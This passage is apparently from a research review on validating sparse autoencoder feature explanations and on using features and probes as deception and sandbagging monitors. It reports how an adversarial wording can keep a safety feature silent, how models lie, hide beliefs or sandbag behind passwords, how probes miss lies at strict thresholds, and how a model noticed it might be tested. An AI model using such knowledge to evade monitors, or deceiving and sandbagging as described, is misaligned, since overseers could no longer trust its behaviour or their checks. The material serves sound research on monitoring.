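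An explanation can therefore pass a synonym test and fail on a carefully chosen token. The synonym test is more relevant to a claim about the feature's usual role, because the chosen token may push the network into a state that it rarely or never reached on its training data, and the feature's behaviour there may not reveal anything about its behaviour elsewhere. Generated text can unintentionally cause the same problem, as with the sentence full of Dart terms that activated the feature above its listed maximum.

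Adversarial inputs can be informative even when they are unnatural, because safety often depends on unusual inputs. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who writes prompts to evade a safety system that relies on SAE features. Suppose the system relies on a "harmful request" feature that misses one in 100,000 harmful requests in ordinary use, or about ten in a million. Someone who discovers a wording that keeps the feature inactive can use it every time, and the average from ordinary use then no longer describes the requests the system receives. The risk depends instead on whether such a wording exists and how hard it is to find, which an adversarial search tests directly.

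This reply applies when someone has a reason to choose inputs on which the explanation fails, but it doesn't make every adversarial result relevant to every claim. For example, if a researcher uses the same feature to estimate how common harmful requests were in last month's conversations, a wording that appeared in none of those conversations doesn't affect her estimate.

A feature can also fail while the network still represents the concept. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful. On the altered prompts, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than on the originals. The activations therefore still contained the information, even though the search had changed which SAE features were active. But the search targeted only the SAE features, so the result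 doesn't show that the classifiers would withstand a search aimed at them.

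## Tests that a score depends on the explanation and the model

Under the comparable-accuracy principle, the scorer should judge the concept equally well in cases and controls. Even well-chosen controls don't guarantee this. If a program prepares the two kinds of excerpt differently, the scorer can use that difference to tell them apart and get a high score without using the explanation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that the scoring pipeline's settings affected scores more than the SAE's design did. But as Chen points out, varying the settings can't reveal a cue that is present under every setting.

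### Counting marks instead of reading

Chen measured how well simple rules can score when they ignore both the text and the explanation. The main data were 1,001 runs of fuzzing (the method with marked tokens) that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen SAE features from GPT-2 small.

Neuronpedia's software marks cases and controls differently. In a case, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the excerpt. A control has no activations, so the software marks as many tokens as are active in the average case, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 30% level, so controls get more marks than cases, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

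Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen recreated them with a version of the same software. In every run, the software also reproduced the stored order of the excerpts. That order depends on the number of marks on the controls, so the match is good evidence that the number is right.

The table compares the balanced accuracy of three rules with that of the language models that originally scored the explanations.

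| Scorer or rule | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, using the explanation | 0.838 | 0.794 |
| "Yes" unless the excerpt has the controls' number of marks | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| "Yes" if the excerpt has fewer marks than the most heavily marked one in the run | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| "Yes" if the marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.730 |

The first rule requires knowing how many marks the controls have, and the scorer doesn't have that information. The other two require only the marks. Chen thought of these two after seeing the data, then tested them unchanged on 500 more GPT-2 features. They reached 0.902 and 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The Gemma results come from only 27 runs on 12 features, too few to show whether either of these two rules beats the language models there.

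The current version of the delphi library has a different cue. In Chen's reconstruction, the library marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every control. A rule that answers "yes" whenever that token is unmarked scores 0.978.

### The limit for any rule that reads only the marks

Chen also derives the highest balanced accuracy that such a rule can reach. It depends on the total variation distance between the marks on cases and the marks on controls, which measures how much the two distributions differ. To calculate it, take the difference between the two groups' shares for each possible set of marks, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the sum. The limit is then

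balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + total variation distance)

For example, suppose excerpts have one, two or three marks in these proportions:

| Marks | Share of cases | Share of controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | +50 points |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | −50 points |

The total variation distance is (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5, so no rule based on the number of marks can exceed 0.75. The rule "yes if there is one mark" reaches this limit because it accepts 60% of cases and rejects 90% of controls.

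The limit holds because balanced accuracy equals ½ × (1 + share of cases accepted − share of controls accepted). Each row that a rule accepts adds its share of the cases minus its share of the controls to the expression in brackets. The best rule accepts only the rows where this difference is positive, and those differences add up to the total variation distance.

In Chen's data, all the controls in a run have the same number of marks. On average, about 6% of the cases also have that number, so the distance between the two distributions of mark counts is about 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. This gives a limit of about 0.97, which the first rule reaches.

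If the marks on cases and controls have the same distribution, the distance is zero and every rule that uses only the marks has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5. Chen matched the distributions by giving each control the marks of a case of the same length. The first rule's balanced accuracy was 0.499 on these items, down from 0.969.

### Whether the cues changed the published results

Counting marks would have worked, but neither language model seems to have relied on it. When Chen ran Llama 3.1 70B on the original items and on the ones with matched marks, its accuracy of 0.861 changed by only 0.001. Gemma 3 27B did slightly better with matched marks, by 0.028.

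Some evidence suggests that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the original scorers, used the position of the marks. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 excerpts are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the middle token of a case almost always has a mark. Gemini accepted cases with an unmarked middle token 24 percentage points less often than other cases from the same run. For Llama the difference was 4 points, which could be chance. Cases with an unmarked middle token may also be harder to judge, but Llama's small difference on the same excerpts suggests that difficulty does not fully explain Gemini's result.

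Chen concludes that the level of a score on these data is little evidence about the explanation, since counting marks would achieve more than 0.84. This doesn't show that published rankings are wrong. Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for an SAE with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000. On items that Chen rebuilt for the same two SAEs, the counting rule scored 0.028 lower on the larger one, so a scorer that counted marks would have narrowed the published gap. With Llama as the scorer, matching the marks changed the gap between the two SAEs by only 0.004. However, Llama scored the smaller SAE slightly higher even with the original marks, so this test could not confirm the published ranking.

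Matching the marks also leaves cues in the text. In a control excerpt, a mark may land on a word like "of", which few explanations describe, so a scorer could reject the excerpt without knowing the explanation. Testing for this requires changing the explanation while keeping the excerpts the same.

### Position and order in simulation

Centring the excerpts also gives the scorer a cue in simulation, where it predicts the activation of every token. The strongest activation is on the middle token in 91.3% of Neuronpedia's GPT-2 cases. A rule that predicts an activation only on the middle token has an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. None of the language models that Chen used as scorers did as well as this rule on the features they scored.

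To remove the cue, Chen cut new 64-token excerpts from web text, with the strongest activation at a random position. The middle-token rule then scored 0.003. Repeating this requires putting the usual start-of-text marker before each excerpt when running the network. When Chen recomputed activations on the old excerpts, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's was 0.082 without the marker and 0.978 with it.

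Scores were higher on the old excerpts than on the new ones, but centring did not cause the difference. Chen cut the same activating passages to 17 or 64 tokens, with and without centring. For Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text, the shorter excerpts raised scores by 0.084, while centring lowered them by 0.006.

With the top-and-random sampling that Bills and colleagues used, much of an explanation's score can also come from telling strongly activating excerpts from random ones. For 400 of their neurons, a predictor that gives every token its excerpt's true average activation has a correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulation. No scorer could use this predictor, since it requires the true activations, but it shows how far differences between excerpts can raise the correlation. An explanation that captures these differences deserves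 some credit, but it may not identify which tokens matter. Chen therefore recommends also reporting the correlation within excerpts, which differences between excerpts can't raise.

### Shuffled explanations

Epidemiologists check for bias with a negative-control test, which repeats a measurement where they know there is no effect. For example, the 1981 coffee study could have compared patients with broken wrists to the same controls. If coffee had also seemed to cause broken wrists, it would probably have been because the controls drank unusually little coffee. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* notes that economists and political scientists call a similar check a placebo test.

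A negative control must be subject to the same bias as the original measurement. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises investigators to decide in advance which bias they are looking for and its expected direction. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, warns that a result close to zero can also come from two biases that cancel out.

The simplest negative control for an explanation is to give the scorer a different feature's explanation and change nothing else. If the score stays high, it doesn't depend on the explanation. On the new excerpts for 49 features, Chen found that Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The right explanation did better for 46 of the 49. Almost all of the 0.331 came from ranking tokens within excerpts, and only 0.045 from telling excerpts apart. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right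 explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

Some scorers fail this test. On the neurons from Bills and colleagues, two small open models of the same type as Jev scored close to zero and did no better with the right explanations than with shuffled ones. Chen also trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a neuron in Neuronpedia's centred excerpts. It scored 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438 when trained without them, so it could achieve most of its score from the excerpts alone.

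Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if the score beats the best rule that ignores the explanation, and falls to that rule's level or below when the explanations are shuffled. This is a minimum standard, because a shuffled explanation is usually about an unrelated subject and so is as easy to beat as a random control. For a neuron that fires on days of the week, even the broad explanation "words to do with time" would do far better than one about computer code. A more demanding test would swap in the explanation of a similar feature, for the same reason that McCann compares features with their neighbours.

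### Random directions and untrained networks

A score can depend on the explanation without depending on anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It argues that researchers should therefore test their findings against explicit alternatives.

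Each of the following negative controls replaces a different part of the procedure:

| Part replaced | Replacement | What an unchanged score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Another feature's explanation | The score doesn't depend on the explanation |
| SAE's learned directions | Random directions | The score doesn't depend on what the SAE learned |
| Network's learned weights | Random weights | The score doesn't depend on what the network learned |

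Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the second kind of replacement. They trained some SAEs with the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, frozen at its random starting values, and others with the decoder, which holds the features' directions, frozen instead. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

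Each feature's explanation was scored on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that did not. Average accuracy was 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and about 0.87 for soft-frozen ones. The next table shows three other measures for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the network's activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing accuracy is how well the single most useful feature identifies a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact in the network's answers without altering others.

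| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE comes closest to the ordinary one overall, but it is a weak negative control because its directions can still learn a good deal. This network's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that size a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept's direction. Training can raise this to about 0.6 within the soft-frozen limit. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of matching a concept's direction exactly, but a partial match may be enough for a good score.

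The encoder of a soft-frozen SAE also trains without restriction. Explanations describe when a feature fires, so an SAE with a frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison for them. Its results were much worse, and only about 30% of its features had explanations with an accuracy above 0.7. On the other measures, ordinary SAEs were significantly better than frozen and soft-frozen ones in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

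Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the network's weights instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the original token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input). A language model then explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

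The AUROC curves of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, with a clearer gap for the smaller models. Heap and colleagues also included a noise control, in which a trained model received a new random embedding each time a token appeared. Its scores were close to 0.5.

### Empty scores or structure in the text

Shuffled explanations and the noise control both bring scores close to chance, so the scores evidently measure something about how well an explanation fits, even if a network that has learned nothing gets good scores. The scorer is also unlikely to have been following the marks, because the same software would have left the same kind of cue in the noise control.

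More likely, much of the structure comes from the text. An untrained network gives every occurrence of "Thursday" the same embedding, and its random weights preserve some of the difference between this embedding and others. An SAE can then find a feature that fires on "Thursday", and the explanation "the word 'Thursday'" is correct. The good scores disappear when the noise control removes this regularity.

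Heap and colleagues found further evidence for this reading in the tokens that activate each feature. Features in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens, while those in the trained networks fired on a wider range, increasingly so in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. In experiments with artificial data, random networks preserved the sparse structure of their inputs and sometimes seemed to increase it. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains the results for language models. They claim only that average explanation scores don't show whether SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones.

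How much this result matters therefore depends on what a researcher claims. She needs a comparison with an untrained network to say that the trained network learned to represent days of the week, but not to say that a feature fires on "Thursday".

Harder controls, such as near misses, can't replace a comparison with an untrained network. An untrained network may have a feature that fires on every "Thursday" and nothing else. Its explanation is simple and exact, so near misses can't refute it. A trained network's feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" is more interesting, but it is easier to describe wrongly. With near misses as controls, the untrained network could even score higher than the trained one.

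Some measures do separate trained from random features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used photographs that people had labelled with concepts to compare SAEs for the image model CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores based on matching features to these labels fell sharply for both baselines, but a score for whether each feature stands for a single concept barely changed.

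### Matched random features

Researchers also test features by changing them and observing the network's output. This tests claims about what a feature does to the output, which are separate from claims about what activates it. Changing many features at once can disrupt a network regardless of what they represent, so researchers need to change other features as a control.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, automatically grouped features in Gemma-2-2B and labelled the groups with concepts such as "Texas" or "Austin". The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Given a prompt like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they suppressed some or all of the groups for the original city, state and capital, and amplified the corresponding groups for another state. They then tested whether the model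 named the other state's capital.

The comparison used random sets of features from outside all the labelled groups, with the same number of features in each layer. The table shows how often each method produced the intended answer.

| Questions | Pairs tested | Labelled features | Matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
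| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

To check whether the labelled features worked better only because they had more influence on the output, Birardi and Paulo chose the most influential features regardless of label, up to the same total influence. These produced the intended capital in only 4.2% of pairs. The labelled method did have an advantage over the random method, because it could use the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair rather than the best of three random sets. But even if the random method's success rate rose in proportion to the number of attempts, it would reach only about 1.6% for state capitals.

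The choice of outcome mattered as much as the choice of control. In three of the four sets of questions, the random features suppressed the model's original answer more than the labelled ones did. If the researchers had measured only this suppression, they could have concluded that the labels were worthless. Without the random controls, they could have taken the suppression by the labelled features as evidence that the labels were right.

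Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used artificial controls called knockoffs. Enkhbayar generated a copy of each of 512 very active features in Pythia-70M. Each copy kept the original's correlations with the other features but had no information of its own about whether a film review was positive. A classifier was then given the originals and the copies together. If an original has no real connection with the reviews' sentiment, the classifier should be as likely to rely more on the copy as on the original. The number of copies it relies on much more than their originals therefore gives an estimate of how many originals stand out by chance.

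This method selected 129 features, aiming to keep false discoveries to about 10% or less. That guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the real activations. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which poorly matches features that are zero on most inputs. The method also tested only for sentiment, so it can't show that the other 383 features are noise, since they may represent something else.

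### Positive controls

A negative control can show that a score is too easy to get. If a test finds nothing, researchers need a positive control, a case where the effect is known to be present, to learn whether the test could have found it. Jedryszek and Crook's check on features for single amino acids served as one, and it revealed that their program was cutting off the language model's answers.

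Chen ran a positive control for the test of whether the middle-token cue changes the ranking of features. The original test would have indicated harm if Jev's scores on the centred excerpts had correlated more strongly with the middle-token rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on the new excerpts. It didn't, because the rank correlations were 0.51 with the rule's scores and 0.73 with Jev's own. For the control, Chen made the cue stronger by repeating the middle token in centred excerpts. This raised Jev's scores by 0.063, but the test didn't indicate harm in any of 200 trials, even when every feature had the cue.

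The cue had raised the scores of most features without changing their order much, so the test had little harm to detect. On simulated rankings, the test detected harm only once the middle-token rule made up about 60% of the mixture that determined the scores. The original result is therefore weak evidence that the rankings are sound.

A positive control can also fail because the effect isn't there. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a skin image lead a classifier to diagnose melanoma. Their method generates images in which one feature, such as pigmentation, gradually increases, and measures how the classifier's output changes. To check the method, they trained classifiers to detect a single known feature and tested whether it could identify that feature.

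One of these classifiers was supposed to detect a blue-whitish veil, a hazy area over a lesion. The method failed the test because it attributed the classifier's output mainly to blood vessels and pigmentation. The classifier's training images caused this failure. Very few images had a veil, so the groups with high and low veil labels differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in that label, but by 1.22 in the blood vessel label. The classifier had probably learned the larger difference, and the method may have been right about it. A competing method called TCAV passed the same test, but it used examples from the same faulty labels.

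Rahman and colleagues then paired each training image labelled high for a feature with one labelled low for it but similar in the six other labelled features. The new method identified the right feature for all 16 classifiers trained on such pairs, while TCAV did so for 11. The new method also succeeded with all 12 classifiers whose labels came from a second model, although these covered only three of the four features.

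A positive control for neurons needs the same care. If a researcher trains a detector for mentions of Paris and most of her examples are in French, it may learn to detect French instead. An explanation method that correctly labels it "French text" would then fail her test.

The melanoma study also shows why one negative control may not be enough. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses. Their rule for deciding whether the method had found the right feature would have accepted four of them as pigmentation detectors. A better measure was the top feature's lead over the next, relative to the normal spread of the classifier's outputs. For pigmentation, blood vessels and pigment network, this measure separated 23 of the 24 matched classifiers from all the shuffled ones. For the fourth feature, signs that the lesion was regressing, the lead was close to zero.

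The number of negative controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If a real result beats all 18 shuffled ones, the probability of this happening by chance is still 1 in 19, or 5.3%. A single neuron's explanation would have to beat at least 19 shuffled explanations to bring that probability down to 5%.

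## Which controls a safety argument needs

A developer who monitors an SAE feature labelled "deception" usually wants to use its activity to draw a conclusion about the model, such as "the model is not deceiving its users". An explanation predicts when a unit fires, whereas a developer using the unit as an alarm predicts what the model is doing from the unit's firing, so precision and recall swap meanings. Clearer terms for an alarm are its detection rate (the share of deceptive responses that set it off), its false-alarm rate (the share of honest responses that set it off) and the share of its alarms that are real.

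Safety arguments make four main claims about such features, and each claim needs different test inputs. Each set of inputs has a convenient substitute, but using it undermines one of the claim's premises.

| Claim | Inputs it needs | Convenient substitute | Premise that fails with the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This feature fires when the model deceives" | Varied cases in which the model itself deceives | Texts about deception, or one kind of prompted lie | The cases represent the deception that matters |
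| "It fires only then" | Honest inputs that resemble deception, and inputs designed to set the feature off | Random chat | Nothing else the model will meet sets off the feature |
| "An alarm is rarely false" | Natural deployment traffic, with deception as rare as it really is | A balanced test set | The test mixes honest and deceptive responses as deployment does |
| "It stayed silent, so nothing was wrong" | Known cases of the feared kind | A record of few false alarms | The feature would have fired if something had been wrong |

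People make the same claims about probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Like a neuron's activation, a probe's score is a single number computed inside the network.

### Cases in which the model deceives

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with promising labels fire when a model lies. They put language models into a late round of a game of hidden identities, where a player who admits to leading the enemy side will probably lose. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy fired reliably. The study was small and preliminary, but the result is easy to understand, because a feature that fires on stories of betrayal can be correctly labeled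 "deception and betrayal" even if it never fires when the model itself lies.

A lie told in a game may also be the wrong kind of case for testing a deception detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only be following a reflex. A model told to hide a security breach from a visiting president may be writing fiction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply to such a prompt included stage directions. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make it say otherwise, so its false answers may have been sincere.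 A deception detector that doesn't flag any of these cases may be correct.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to get better cases by training 13 models to hide something they openly reason about. One model reasons that the user is female, chooses French word endings to match, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. A deception probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on the trained ones. A second probe, which reads the model's activations while the model answers "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Someone who tested either probe only on prompted lies would greatly overestimate how well it detects lies in general.

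The best detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, was a language model that read the trained models' written reasoning. But when Cooney and colleagues checked that the models held their hidden beliefs, they removed any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. This selection bias, which they acknowledge, favours cases that a reader of the reasoning can detect.

### Honest inputs that look deceptive

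To show that a feature fires *only* when the model deceives, researchers need control inputs that match the deceptive ones in everything except the deceit. *Case Study*, a web page on the validity of SAE features, gives sarcasm, fiction and hypotheticals as examples, and notes that researchers usually evaluate features on the inputs that activate them most.

Cooney and colleagues asked the model with the secret about gender 78 questions on that subject and, as controls, 80 questions in the same format about things it did not know, such as the user's age or hair colour. A detector that reacts to any personal question would give false alarms on the controls, but random chat would rarely reveal this problem because it would contain few such questions.

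*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used whole models as adversarial controls. A red team trained two models to sandbag, or hide their abilities during a test, unless the prompt contained a password, and prepared three harmless models as decoys. It also taught some of the models odd habits, including using double negatives and repeating the options in multiple-choice questions, because it expected these to trigger deception probes. The habits triggered the probes on one harmless model and one sandbagger.

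A blue team then had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, it classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, mainly because it relied on transcripts and on changes in performance under different prompts. Its probes had correctly pointed to one sandbagger, Cedar, on many tests, but the team didn't trust them enough to use the result because it could see that double negatives were causing false alarms and had no clean way to correct for them. Ordinary chat contains too few double negatives to have exposed this weakness in advance, just as it rarely shows that a "reasoning" feature fires on the word "wait".

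### Alarms in ordinary traffic

Suppose we swap the roles in the running example, so that 100 of 1,000,000 responses are deceptive. An alarm sounds on 90 of the deceptive responses and 9,999 of the honest ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.89%) are then real, although about 99% would be real in a test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses.

The base-rate correction is harder to make here than for an explanation. Researchers can count how often a unit fires, but nobody knows how often a deployed model deceives. If one response in 100 were deceptive, 48% of the alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, the share would be 8.3%. The developer can estimate the share directly by having people check a random sample of alarms from deployment. Those people would still find it difficult to decide which responses are deceptive, for the reasons Smith and colleagues give.

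Researchers often set a probe's threshold on ordinary chat to limit false alarms. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that 1% of responses in Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, would count as lies. The results suggest that this threshold did not transfer well to the trained liars. The first probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on them, which means it ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four. But its balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to guessing, because the threshold left most lies and honest answers on the same side.

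Calibration details can change a headline result. According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe of this kind detected at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probe scored each response by averaging over its tokens, but the published code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled from all the ordinary responses. When Cooney and colleagues set it using whole responses, the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold was evidently too low and would have flagged more than 1% of the ordinary responses.

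*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for language models that use tools, shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases at a strict threshold. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the false-alarm rate on neutral turns was 2%, but only 18.9% when that rate was 1%. These false-alarm rates are for single turns, while the detection rates are for whole runs. If one flagged turn is enough to flag a run, and turns are independent, a neutral run of 20 turns has an 18% chance of being flagged at the stricter threshold, about the same as a run that contains falsification.

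The choice of ordinary chat matters too. In the sandbagging game, the blue team compared probe scores with a baseline from a small set of harmless conversations that the tested models hadn't written. Maple, a harmless model, scored high relative to this baseline, which made the blue team suspicious. Taylor and colleagues later found that the effect disappeared when they used Alpaca, a larger and more varied dataset. But Alpaca isn't deployment traffic either, and a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on it could give a much higher or lower rate on coding sessions. A developer whose model mostly edits code should therefore set the threshold on those sessions.

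### What silence shows

The argument from silence has three premises:

1. If the model did the feared thing, the feature would very probably fire.
2. The recordings include the responses and tokens on which this would happen.
3. The feature did not fire.

A low false-alarm rate supports none of them. A feature that never fires has no false alarms at all.

The safety argument therefore depends on the detection rate for the feared behaviour, just as the value of a failed adversarial search depends on how often the search finds exceptions that exist. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a response is deceptive, a negative result from a feature with a detection rate of 18.9% and a false-alarm rate of 1% lowers that chance only to 45%. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a safety argument that must put the probability of a dangerous hidden goal below 5%. Lowering the probability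 that far from 50% with one negative result would require a detection rate of about 95%. Showing that a feature meets this rate, with 95% confidence, takes at least 59 independent known cases with no misses. Taylor and colleagues had four sandbagging models, including those from a trial game.

Watching the model for longer doesn't solve the problem. If the feature doesn't respond to the kind of deception we are worried about, it will stay inactive whether that deception occurs once or 1,000 times.

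Reading ordinary traffic doesn't solve this either. In the swapped example, ten of the 989,911 responses that don't trigger the alarm are deceptive. A researcher who reads 3,000 of these at random has a 97% chance of finding no deception. If she finds none, the rule of three tells her only that the alarm missed fewer than about 990 deceptive responses. Since it caught 90, its detection rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 100%. Ordinary traffic is the right source of controls for false alarms, but it is almost useless for measuring missed cases when deception is this rare.

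Researchers therefore make known positives by training models to misbehave. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, show that the training method strongly affects how well interpretability tools detect the behaviour. They used seven methods to plant harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models, and adjusted the training so that the habits appeared about equally often. Detection of the same habit still varied widely. A habit was often harder to detect when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal training than when they had added it afterwards, which is the usual method. Habits learned from another model's outputs were generally harder still. A high detection rate on the usual kind of trained model may therefore not carry over to behaviour that arises in other ways.

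The test is also circular, as both Smith and Cooney and their colleagues discuss. Researchers can include a lie among the known positives only after showing that the model believes something else, which already amounts to detecting the lie. The test therefore leaves out lies that nobody can verify. If researchers take their labels from the model's written reasoning, they also count any deception the model doesn't write down as an honest control.

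### Discovery by contrast

Researchers label many safety-relevant features by comparing inputs that show some behaviour, such as deception, with baseline inputs that don't, and looking for features that are more active on the first set. The choice of baseline then determines which feature they label the "deception feature".

Suppose a researcher has 100 conversations in which a model lies to its manager about a share trade. The table shows how often four hypothetical features fire on these conversations and on three possible baselines.

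| What the feature responds to | Lies about a trade | Honest reports of a trade | Fiction about a lying trader | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2% |
| False statements | 80% | 5% | 80% | 1% |
| Replying to a manager | 90% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Misleading a real listener | 50% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

If she uses honest reports as the baseline, the feature for false statements shows the largest difference, at 75 percentage points. With fiction as the baseline, it is the feature for replying to a manager, at 85 points. With recipes, it is the feature for share trading, at 93 points. She would call a different feature "deception" each time, and none of them would be the one that responds to misleading a real listener.

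She does better by ranking each feature by the smallest of its three differences. The feature for misleading a real listener then scores 48 points, and the other three score zero. This works because each baseline rules out a different rival explanation, but the ranking can't rule out an explanation that none of the baselines covers. Another baseline, such as bluffing in a card game, might show that the top feature is not specific to deception either. That feature also fires on only half of the lies, so its inactivity would be weak evidence that there was no lie.

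The other half of DeLeeuw and colleagues' study, which used 149 prompts about insider trading, compared responses in which the model made the trade with responses in which it refused. The features that differed most included ones for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. DeLeeuw and colleagues see these as evidence of meaningful patterns in ethical decisions. A simpler explanation is that a trade order contains a quantity, unlike a refusal. Lawful trades would have been a better baseline, because they contain orders too.

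A very small contrast set has the same weakness. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a probe whose "deception direction" comes from two pairs of examples. Any other difference shared by both pairs becomes part of the direction.

After the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues knew which models were which and looked for suspicious SAE features by comparing activations on capability tests with activations on Alpaca. One feature, labelled "the assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", rose more from Alpaca to the tests in Cedar than it did in the original model or in Cedar with its password. But it was not unusually active in Cedar overall. Much of the contrast arose because Cedar's activations on Alpaca, the baseline, were lower than expected. The difference appeared only after the researchers shifted the scores to line up on Alpaca.

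Taylor and colleagues also found a potentially misleading result in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging. Its most active feature on the tests represented explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request, although it refused nothing. This feature was not among the top 20 on Alpaca. A blue team that saw only this contrast could have taken it as a sign of sandbagging. The original model would have made a good second baseline, but under the game's rules the blue team did not have access to it. Taylor and colleagues remained "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped.

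Even a well-chosen contrast doesn't show what will happen if developers suppress the feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such scores generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. In one example, two quantities are always equal, but the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone doesn't change the output.

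They then tested this on four language models with tasks such as naming a country's language. For each feature, they predicted how switching it off would change the model's confidence in its answer. Predictions based on how the feature and the output varied together got the direction right in only 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in the activations, got it right in 91% to 97%. The first method scored low partly because it used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for any feature that didn't fire there, and the scoring counted a prediction of no change as wrong.

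Guo and colleagues also compared prompts only within groups that shared the same task, answer and length. When they pooled the groups for a task, differences in answer and length typically accounted for most of the association. The same could easily happen with deception, for instance if lies are longer than honest replies.

### Random features and other baselines in system cards

AI developers have begun to include such evidence in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* uses several kinds of control to examine whether the model behaved well only because it recognised tests. In 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, the model never did, but it remarked more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test.

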